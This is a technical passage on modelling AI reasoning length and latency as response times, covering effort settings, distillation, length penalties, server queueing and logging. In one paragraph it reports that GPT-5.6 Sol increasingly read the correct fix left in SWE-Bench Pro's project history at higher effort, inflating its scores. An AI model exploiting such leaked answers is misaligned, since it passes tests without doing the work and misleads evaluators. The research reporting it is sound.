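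The multiplier varies by task, though. Going from low to extra-high effort raised the cost of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 2.5 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of terminal tasks, and 4.5 on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. These dollar costs include input tokens, which the model processes again at each step of a long task. On SWE-Bench Pro, input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60 per task, and the remainder, for output, rose from about $0.10 to $0.64. The number of model calls roughly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4. Output therefore grew about sixfold per task but only about threefold per call, so the change in τ depends on whether the evaluator counts a task or a call as an item.

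In tasks with many calls, less reasoning can increase both the number of calls and the cost. GPT-5.6 Luna needed 21.5 calls with reasoning switched off, compared with 5.4 on the same tasks at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much.

Effort also changes how a model solves a task. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment left the correct repair in the project's history, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. In the log-normal model, labour is a property of the item, but finding an existing repair is a different kind of labour from working one out. The accuracy gain from higher effort is also hard to interpret, because GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59% when Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access.

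The names of effort settings don't indicate how much a model's reasoning will change between them, and the same name can mean different amounts of reasoning in different models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), average reasoning tokens never fell as effort rose, but the models' highest averages ranged from 1,076 tokens per trial for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7,611 for GPT-5.2.

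### What a slower pace buys

The benchmark *GIM* measures the accuracy side of the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) gave 820 problems to 22 models, 11 of them at several effort levels, and estimated ability on a common scale for each combination of model and level. From low to high effort, ability rose by 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 0.62 for GPT-5.4. On an item with a discrimination of 1, a gain of 0.92 raises the expected score from 50% to about 72%. GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 from high to extra-high effort, well within the uncertainty.

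These are points on van der Linden's curve θ(τ), which is steep for some models and nearly flat for others. The slope also depends on the kind of item. Going from low to medium effort raised ability by 0.42 on average for spatial and intuitive problems but by 0.17 for problems about following constraints. A single estimate of the gain in ability therefore doesn't fit every item, and a single estimate of the change in length may not either.

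Raising a model's reasoning effort can bring almost no gain in accuracy over a wide range. When GPT-5.4 classified text messages in *Much Ado about Prompting*, no step from low to extra-high effort improved its accuracy significantly. Comparing single runs can also suggest a decline where there is none. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. Sun and colleagues repeated runs on another software benchmark and found such reversals about as often as chance would produce.

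### Does length reflect learned verbosity?

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, used a similar experiment to argue against de Varda and colleagues. They removed GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning trace or set its effort to low, medium or high, and accuracy changed little on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as when adding one-digit numbers, although people took longer to add the two-digit numbers.

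Vankov and colleagues argue that if trace length reflected human-like reasoning, longer traces should have improved accuracy. They suggest that the training data pairs harder problems with longer worked solutions. A model could then learn to write more on problems that look hard, even if it doesn't need the extra text.

De Varda and colleagues replied that models write more as problems become more complex. In Hu and Wang's account of the exchange, long traces for sums such as 2 + 2 reflect a minimum length on trivial items. Hu and Wang's data support part of this reply. They compared easier and harder arithmetic in four ways, such as sums with and without carrying, and the harder version had the longer average trace in 47 of 48 comparisons. But a difference can be consistent and still very small, and the 48 comparisons reuse the same items and the same two models.

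The flat accuracy is less damaging than Vankov and colleagues suggest. Doubling the time an adult has to add 7 and 5 will hardly improve their accuracy, yet the time they normally take still depends on which numbers they are adding. The tasks also leave strong models little room to improve. DeepSeek-R1 averages 97% on a similar set of six tasks. Other research does support the suspicion that much of the reasoning text is unnecessary. *Beyond Semantics* reports that models trained on traces unrelated to their problems performed about as well as models trained on correct traces. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a study in which 30% to 60% of reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

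Like Hu's objection, learned verbosity is a problem for the log-normal model only if the extra text doesn't grow in proportion to the rest. This could happen, for example, if training has taught the language model different habits for different kinds of item.

### Comparing answers at the same token limit

A shorter trace may mean that a model found the answer sooner, or only that it stopped sooner. Plotting final accuracy against final length can't distinguish the two. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) therefore compared paired runs of the same question at the same token limit in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, using 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 questions on many subjects from MMLU-Pro. If a run was still going at the limit, they closed its reasoning and took the answer option the model gave the highest probability. A run that had already finished kept its own answer.

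The token limit has a large effect on accuracy. Qwen3-14B answered 50.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly without reasoning, 60.0% with a limit of 512 tokens, 70.8% with 2,048 and 76.6% with 8,192. An evaluator who tested one prompt with a limit of 2,048 and another with 8,192 could find a gap of about six points even if the prompts had no effect.

The main prompt told Qwen3-14B its token limit and asked for concise reasoning. It shortened the traces by 12% to 17%, measured by geometric means, and mostly left accuracy unchanged at matched limits. The accuracy changes ranged from −0.5 to +1.3 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and from −0.9 to +2.0 on MMLU-Pro. Only the 2.0-point gain, at 512 tokens, was clearly above zero.

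This result fits the log-normal model fairly well. The typical GPQA trace was about four times as long as the typical MMLU-Pro trace, yet a shift in τ of 0.13 to 0.19 accounts for the full range of savings. The averages for the two benchmarks show no sign of a ceiling that affects only long traces, though they can hide unequal shifts on individual questions.

The size of the token limit stated in the prompt had almost no effect on how long the model reasoned. When the limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median trace grew from 3,741 to 3,925 tokens on GPQA Diamond and stayed between 881 and 929 on MMLU-Pro. Stating a numerical budget in the prompt is therefore a poor way to set this model's working pace.

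An instruction to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer cut the median MMLU-Pro trace from 1,083 to 679 tokens and raised accuracy at 512 tokens by 3.8 points. Accuracy also rose by 2.7 points among pairs in which both runs were unfinished at 512 tokens, so the instruction must have changed the reasoning as well as the stopping point. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was only 1.0 point and could be due to chance.

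For GPT-OSS, Carlon and colleagues compared effort settings by cutting each high-effort run at the length where the low- or medium-effort run on the same question had finished. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than those from the cut runs. High effort could still be more accurate when allowed to finish, so this doesn't show that less reasoning makes the models more able. At a limit of 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from questions that only the lower-effort run had finished. When neither run had finished, the differences were small and mixed.

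These data also count against a pure ceiling, which should leave the beginning of a trace unchanged. A classifier could identify the effort setting from the first 64 tokens with 70% accuracy. Low effort seems to start the model on a somewhat different kind of trace, with more digits and operators and fewer mentions of alternative strategies.

A forced cut, by contrast, interrupts the model's reasoning without changing its pace, so accuracy under a cap doesn't measure accuracy at a faster pace. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini was right 67% of the time with no reasoning and 17% with truncated reasoning. Qwen3-14B did better with 512 tokens than with none, so truncated reasoning isn't always worse than no reasoning, and the effect may depend on how the evaluator obtains an answer after the cut.

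### Distillation changes the pattern as well as the pace

Training can change a model's pace more deeply than prompts and effort settings, which act on a finished model. In *distillation*, developers train a smaller student model to imitate a larger teacher's output. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with six students trained on its traces and with the six corresponding models without that training.

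The average within-task correlation between token counts and human times was 0.64 for the teacher, 0.53 for the models without distillation and 0.34 for the students. The students wrote about as much as the teacher overall but distributed the text differently across items. Their distribution correlated with the teacher's at 0.32, no higher than the 0.39 for the models that had never seen the teacher's traces.

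Hu and colleagues explain the change as a constant multiplier, with students using about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer whatever the complexity of the problem. This can't be the whole explanation. A constant multiplier would be ideal for the log-normal model, because distillation would only lower τ by ln 2.44, or 0.89. But adding 0.89 to every log count would leave the correlation with human times at 0.53. The correlation fell to 0.34, so the counts changed unevenly across items. The figure of 2.44 comes from averages for whole models, which can follow a multiplier even if individual items don't.

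Part of the fall could be noise, since each model answered each item only once. If longer traces depend more on chance steps in the reasoning, the students' single responses would correlate less well with any other measure. Repeated runs at a normal temperature would show how much of the new pattern is stable.

Training on shorter solutions can change a model's ability along with its pace, giving it a new trade-off curve between reasoning length and accuracy rather than just moving it along the old one. *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning* describes a medical model that was trained further on short traces written by experts. Its reasoning became about 21% shorter than its parent's, and its accuracy fell significantly, to 41.7%.

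### Rewards that lengthen or shorten reasoning

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, gives developers more direct control over reasoning length. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* reports that training for reasoning lengthens traces and changes how length relates to accuracy. Developers can also include length in the reward, and Sun and colleagues summarise several recent methods for doing so. L1, from 2025, trains models to meet explicit length limits. Moonshot AI penalises Kimi K3 when it exceeds a token budget set for each problem. Thinking Machines Lab trains Inkling with a per-token penalty that varies with the requested effort.

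These methods needn't shift every item equally, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the chance of having the right answer after t tokens is 1 − exp(−t/s), where s is larger for items that need more work, and each token costs c. The reward is

1 − exp(−t/s) − ct

The best point to stop is where one more token raises the chance of success by exactly the penalty per token, c, which gives t = s × ln(1/(cs)). The table compares a high penalty, at which 10,000 tokens cancel the reward for a correct answer, with one a quarter as large.

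| | Best length at the high cost | Best length at the low cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short item (s = 200) | 782 | 1,060 | 1.35 |
| Long item (s = 2,000) | 3,219 | 5,991 | 1.86 |

A model that had learned this trade-off perfectly would lengthen the long item more, in proportion as well as in tokens. On a very demanding item, with s = 12,000, it would give up at once under the high penalty and write about 14,400 tokens under the low one. Real models don't stop this neatly, but a sensible length penalty should produce unequal shifts. A penalty that applies only above a budget would act more like the ceiling that Hu and Wang propose.

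### Which respondent τ describes

The speed τ describes a model at a particular stage of training and under particular settings, including its effort level and instructions. An evaluator should give each combination its own τ, as Patel and colleagues do for ability, and shouldn't reuse that value for a distilled or retrained version.

A separate τ for each effort setting doesn't explain why effort changes length more on some items than on others. Giving each item its own slope φ wouldn't be enough for GPT-OSS. Effort didn't change its length on arithmetic, so the slopes there would have to be close to zero, which would imply that every model writes about the same amount on arithmetic. Fitting separate time intensities for high-effort runs would be more flexible, but high effort means something different in each model.

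The error can be large enough to matter. Suppose an evaluator takes time intensities from runs at the high token cost in the last table and uses them to measure the same model at the low cost. The model would appear to use 35% more tokens than at the high cost on a test of short items, and 86% more on a test of long items. The two estimates of τ would differ by 0.32, even though the model and its settings were the same for both tests.

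## Latency logs and the effect of the serving system

The experiments on effort settings and training mostly counted tokens. Latency is harder to interpret because it also depends on the provider's hardware and software, and on the other requests its servers are handling at the same time.

### Where the time goes

A request first waits in a queue. The server then reads the prompt and generates the response. An agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools such as a web browser, also waits for the tools. For one model call and the tools it uses, the latency is

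L = Q + R + (n − 1)g + H

where Q is the time spent in the queue and on the network, R the time to read the prompt and produce the first token, n the number of output tokens including reasoning, g the seconds per further token, and H the wait for tools. A longer agent run adds up many such calls.

*Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues, 2023) used this formula without the tool term. On dedicated hardware with a fixed prompt length, a linear function of n explained more than 99.9% of the variation in running time. Through commercial interfaces, the paper's time estimates explained 92% to 99.7% of the variation.

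An evaluator usually sees Q and R only as a sum, the *time to first token*. Reading the prompt may be a small part of it. *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that, in a system that reads prompts and generates text on separate machines, reading took only 2% to 23% of the 95th-percentile time to first token, and queueing and moving data between machines took the rest. Prompt length also predicts R poorly, because servers keep the results of reading earlier prompts. *Crossflow* (2026) notes that a long prompt the server has mostly read before may need less work than a short new one.

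With reasoning models, generation often dominates. At 0.02 seconds per token, 4,000 tokens take 80 seconds, and a second or two of waiting hardly matters. Then

ln L ≈ ln n + ln g

so a speed fitted to latency is τ − ln g, the sum of economy and log generation rate described earlier.

### A faster server and a fixed delay

Suppose model B from the earlier examples answers the same three items on two servers and uses the same tokens on both.

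| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on either server | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Latency at 50 tokens per second | 20 s | 80 s | 320 s |
| Latency at 100 tokens per second | 10 s | 40 s | 160 s |

The speed fitted to latency is 0.69 higher on the second server, so B looks twice as fast even though it did identical work. The log-normal formula fits all six times exactly, so the residuals don't show the server's effect.

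Queueing distorts latency in a different way. Suppose model A uses half as many tokens as model B on every item, both run at 100 tokens per second, and every request waits 30 seconds before the server starts on it.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, generation only | 5 s | 20 s | 80 s |
| B, generation only | 10 s | 40 s | 160 s |
| Ratio of B to A | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| A, with the wait | 35 s | 50 s | 110 s |
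| B, with the wait | 40 s | 70 s | 190 s |
| Ratio of B to A | 1.14 | 1.40 | 1.73 |

Without the queue, model A takes 16 times as long on item 3 as on item 1. With the queue, it takes only about 3 times as long. The ratio between the two models' latencies now varies by item, so no pair of speeds reproduces all the latencies. The fitted speeds imply that B takes 1.4 times as long as A, instead of twice as long. Giving each item its own slope φ would fit these six latencies perfectly, but the analyst might then conclude that long items separate fast models from slow ones better than short items do, when the queue is the only cause.

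### How much the serving system changes latency

The order in which a server takes requests can change latency by a large factor. In *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*, which also supplied the log-t fits, Zheng and colleagues kept the model and hardware fixed and changed only the rule for choosing the next request. Their rule favours requests with a short expected output and penalises those that might run very long. With 100 chat requests arriving per second, the average latency per output token was 2.31 times as high under the best competing rule as under theirs, and 4.73 times as high under first come, first served. The mean time to first token was 48 seconds under their rule and 128 seconds under first come, first served.

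Most of that gain must come from shorter waits, since reordering requests doesn't make the chips generate tokens much faster. A server that puts short jobs first also makes long items wait longer. This would widen the differences between short and long items, whereas a fixed delay compresses them, so an evaluator can't assume that queueing always biases latency in the same direction.

Load affects latency under either rule. When arrivals rose from 30 to 100 per second, latency per token rose 3.7-fold under the new rule and 7.4-fold under first come, first served. A server also processes several requests together as a *batch*, which raises total output but usually slows each request. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on one GPU with responses of at most 256 tokens. Latency was 1.83 seconds with one request at a time and 6.54 seconds when the software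 filled the batch continuously, while total output rose from about 140 to 17,700 tokens per second. Verma defines latency only loosely in this test, but it clearly rose with batching.

One user's prompt can also interrupt another user's response. *Tool Waiting and Re-arrival in Compile-Time-Static LLM Serving* (2026) reports a test on a server that couldn't process prompts and generate text in the same step. When a 2,000-token prompt arrived while four other sessions were generating, the gap between those sessions' tokens rose from about 12 to about 373 milliseconds.

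These effects can differ between models. Verma raised the number of tokens that the server may process in one step from 512 to 2,048. The mean time to first token fell from 103 to 72 milliseconds for Qwen3-8B but rose from 4.5 to 9.4 seconds for Qwen3-32B. A single correction for the server would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two models.

### Speculative decoding

Seconds per token can also vary between items. In *speculative decoding*, a faster method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, keeping those that match what it would have generated. The time saved depends on how many drafted tokens the main model keeps and on whether the server has spare capacity for checking.

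Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, measured one such method on arithmetic problems with Llama-3.1-8B. It generated tokens 1.73 times as fast as ordinary decoding when handling one request at a time, but only 1.21 times as fast when handling 128 at once. For coding agents, *AgentSpec* (2026) reports a speedup of more than 2.5 times for single requests and a slowdown with more than 32 simultaneous requests. *JS$^2$* (2026) reports that the number of simultaneous requests at which the benefit disappears also depends on the GPU.

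The saving depends on the text, which is a bigger problem for response-time models. One drafting method copies earlier phrases, so it works well when the output is repetitive. On science questions, it produced roughly 1.6 to 3.7 tokens per step in responses shorter than 4,000 tokens, and 2.7 to 5 in those longer than 13,000. Long reasoning then takes fewer seconds per token than short reasoning, so items differ proportionally less in latency than in token count, even without a queue.

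The server affects token counts much less than it affects latency, but it does affect them. Liu, Yu and colleagues ran the same chat prompts at temperature zero without speculative decoding. The average response was 737 tokens when the server processed one request at a time and 674, about 9% fewer, when it processed 32 together. They attribute such shifts to tiny numerical differences, which can change a token and everything after it.

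### Providers and times of day

Several companies may host the same open model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, analysed calls from the last quarter of 2025. For DeepSeek-V3.2, routing calls among providers gave about 90% more tokens per second on average than using the official service. A difference of that size would raise a speed fitted to latency by 0.64 on the natural-log scale. Some of the researchers work for the company that runs the routing service, and the comparison wasn't randomised. Providers may also modify a model without changing its name, for example by storing its weights less precisely, so two services with the same model name aren't always the same respondent.

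Latency can vary widely even within one provider. Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, sent hourly requests with a fixed question and output length for five days in July 2025. The latency of Llama-3.1-405B ranged from 6.5 to 450 seconds, a factor of 69, and on one day it was lower than the latency of the much smaller Llama-3.1-70B. The latency of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was far steadier, with a standard deviation under 4% of its mean. In a later test, paying OpenAI for priority processing cut GPT-4o's average latency from 9.39 to 5.08 seconds.

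Part of this variation probably follows the working day. Li and colleagues found that requests were fewest between 6 and 8 in the morning and peaked between 3 and 4 in the afternoon, Beijing time. In a five-day test in *Agents of Discovery* (2025), GPT-4.1 responded faster at the weekend. But one weekend is little evidence, and hourly calls over five days can't separate a daily cycle from isolated incidents. Although the variation is well established, the size of any regular cycle remains uncertain.

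Time of day may affect scores too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) mentions pass rates that fluctuated with the hour, probably because of latency, though Anthropic hasn't measured the effect. A time limit would produce this effect, since an agent on a busy server gets less done before the limit. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) suggests that the steps providers take to keep latency down at busy times could also lower output quality. Either way, an evaluator who runs one model on Monday afternoon and another on Sunday morning could mistake a difference in load for a difference in ability.

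### Latency in place of hidden token counts

Latency can substitute for token counts when a provider doesn't disclose the number of reasoning tokens. In *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025) gave four models a logic puzzle about placing tents beside trees and varied the size of the grid. They plotted reasoning tokens against grid size for three of the models, but left out Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking "due to unknown number of thinking tokens" and plotted its response time instead.

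Response time is a reasonable substitute for token count when asking whether one model works longer on larger puzzles. If the seconds per token stay constant, time rises in a straight line wherever token count does, and a fixed wait raises the line without changing its slope. On the log scale of the response-time model, the same wait would flatten the curve. Running the puzzle sizes in random order would keep a slowdown during a busy hour from being mistaken for an effect of size. But we can't tell from the times whether Gemini used more tokens than DeepSeek-R1 on a given puzzle, because the two models ran on different servers.

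Evaluators now need the substitute less often. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* reports that by February 2026 all major providers counted reasoning tokens as output tokens, so the output total includes them even when the reasoning text is hidden.

### What to log

To correct latency for the server, an evaluator needs a record of each part of the formula and of the conditions that affect it.

| Record for each model call | What it is for |
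|---|---|
| Output tokens, including reasoning | Measuring economy directly |
| Prompt tokens, and how many the server had already read | Estimating the reading time |
| Time to first token and total time | Separating waiting from generation |
| Provider, region, service tier and model version | Keeping different servers apart |
| Time of day and number of parallel requests | Detecting changes in load |
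| Start and end of every tool call and retry | Removing time spent outside the model |

Evaluators who run their own servers should also record the GPU, the serving software and its version, the batch settings and any speculative decoding. Verma warns that a label such as "continuous" batching doesn't show which batches actually occurred.

Suppose a response of 2,501 tokens takes 62 seconds and the first token arrives after 12 seconds. The remaining 2,500 tokens take 50 seconds, so g is 0.02 seconds per token. The evaluator can then estimate τ from the token count and report g as a property of the service. This calculation fails if the provider hides the reasoning and sends nothing until the reasoning is finished, because the time to first visible token then includes most of the generation time.

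Narayanan and colleagues offer two corrections for runtimes. They estimate *denoised* runtime from repeated test queries of known length, taking the shortest time for each length because interference can only add time. *Idealized* runtime is the time the model would need on standard hardware and software. OpenAI's older davinci model had a denoised runtime of 0.030 seconds per token and an idealized runtime of 0.081, so OpenAI's serving system was responsible for much of its apparent speed. Davinci was among the best trade-offs between accuracy and speed on all four tasks when measured by raw runtime, but on none when measured by idealized runtime. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) included both measures in its benchmark suite. Idealized runtime can't be calculated for models whose developers keep the necessary architectural details secret.

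### Agents, tools and parallel work

Tools can take up as much of an agent's running time as the model does. Bian and colleagues found that fetching and processing web pages took up to 53.7% of an agent's running time, with a median of about six seconds per page. A slow website would make the agent look slow even if its model worked efficiently.

UK AISI's Inspect software records a *working time* that excludes retries, waits for a free connection and waits for human approval. It includes ordinary tool calls and time in the provider's queue, because Inspect can't distinguish queueing from generation within a successful request. Working time is therefore closer to the model's contribution than clock time is, but the serving system still affects it.

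When an agent does several things at once, elapsed time is a poor measure of how much work it did. Bian and colleagues used a second, smaller model to predict which pages an agent would need and fetch them while the main model was still reasoning. This reduced the time spent waiting for the web by a factor of up to 3.2, but it required extra computation and page requests, some for pages the agent never used.

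Parallel sampling widens the gap between latency and token count. Suppose a system runs a model eight times in parallel on one item and combines the answers. Run lengths have a median of 4,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 0.43 on the log scale, and each run generates 100 tokens per second. The system must wait for the longest run, typically about 7,400 tokens, so it finishes in about 74 seconds, compared with 40 for a typical single run. It takes 1.8 times as long as a single run but generates about 35,000 tokens, nearly nine times as many.

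A team of agents raises the same difficulty, and some agents also have to wait for others. Inspect's working time doesn't add up the time of agents running in parallel, so a team of twenty that works for ten minutes can log the same ten minutes as a single agent. An evaluator who wants τ to measure economy should add up the tokens of every agent, including discarded attempts. Elapsed time depends on the slowest chain of steps that must happen in order. Adding agents can shorten elapsed time while increasing the total work.
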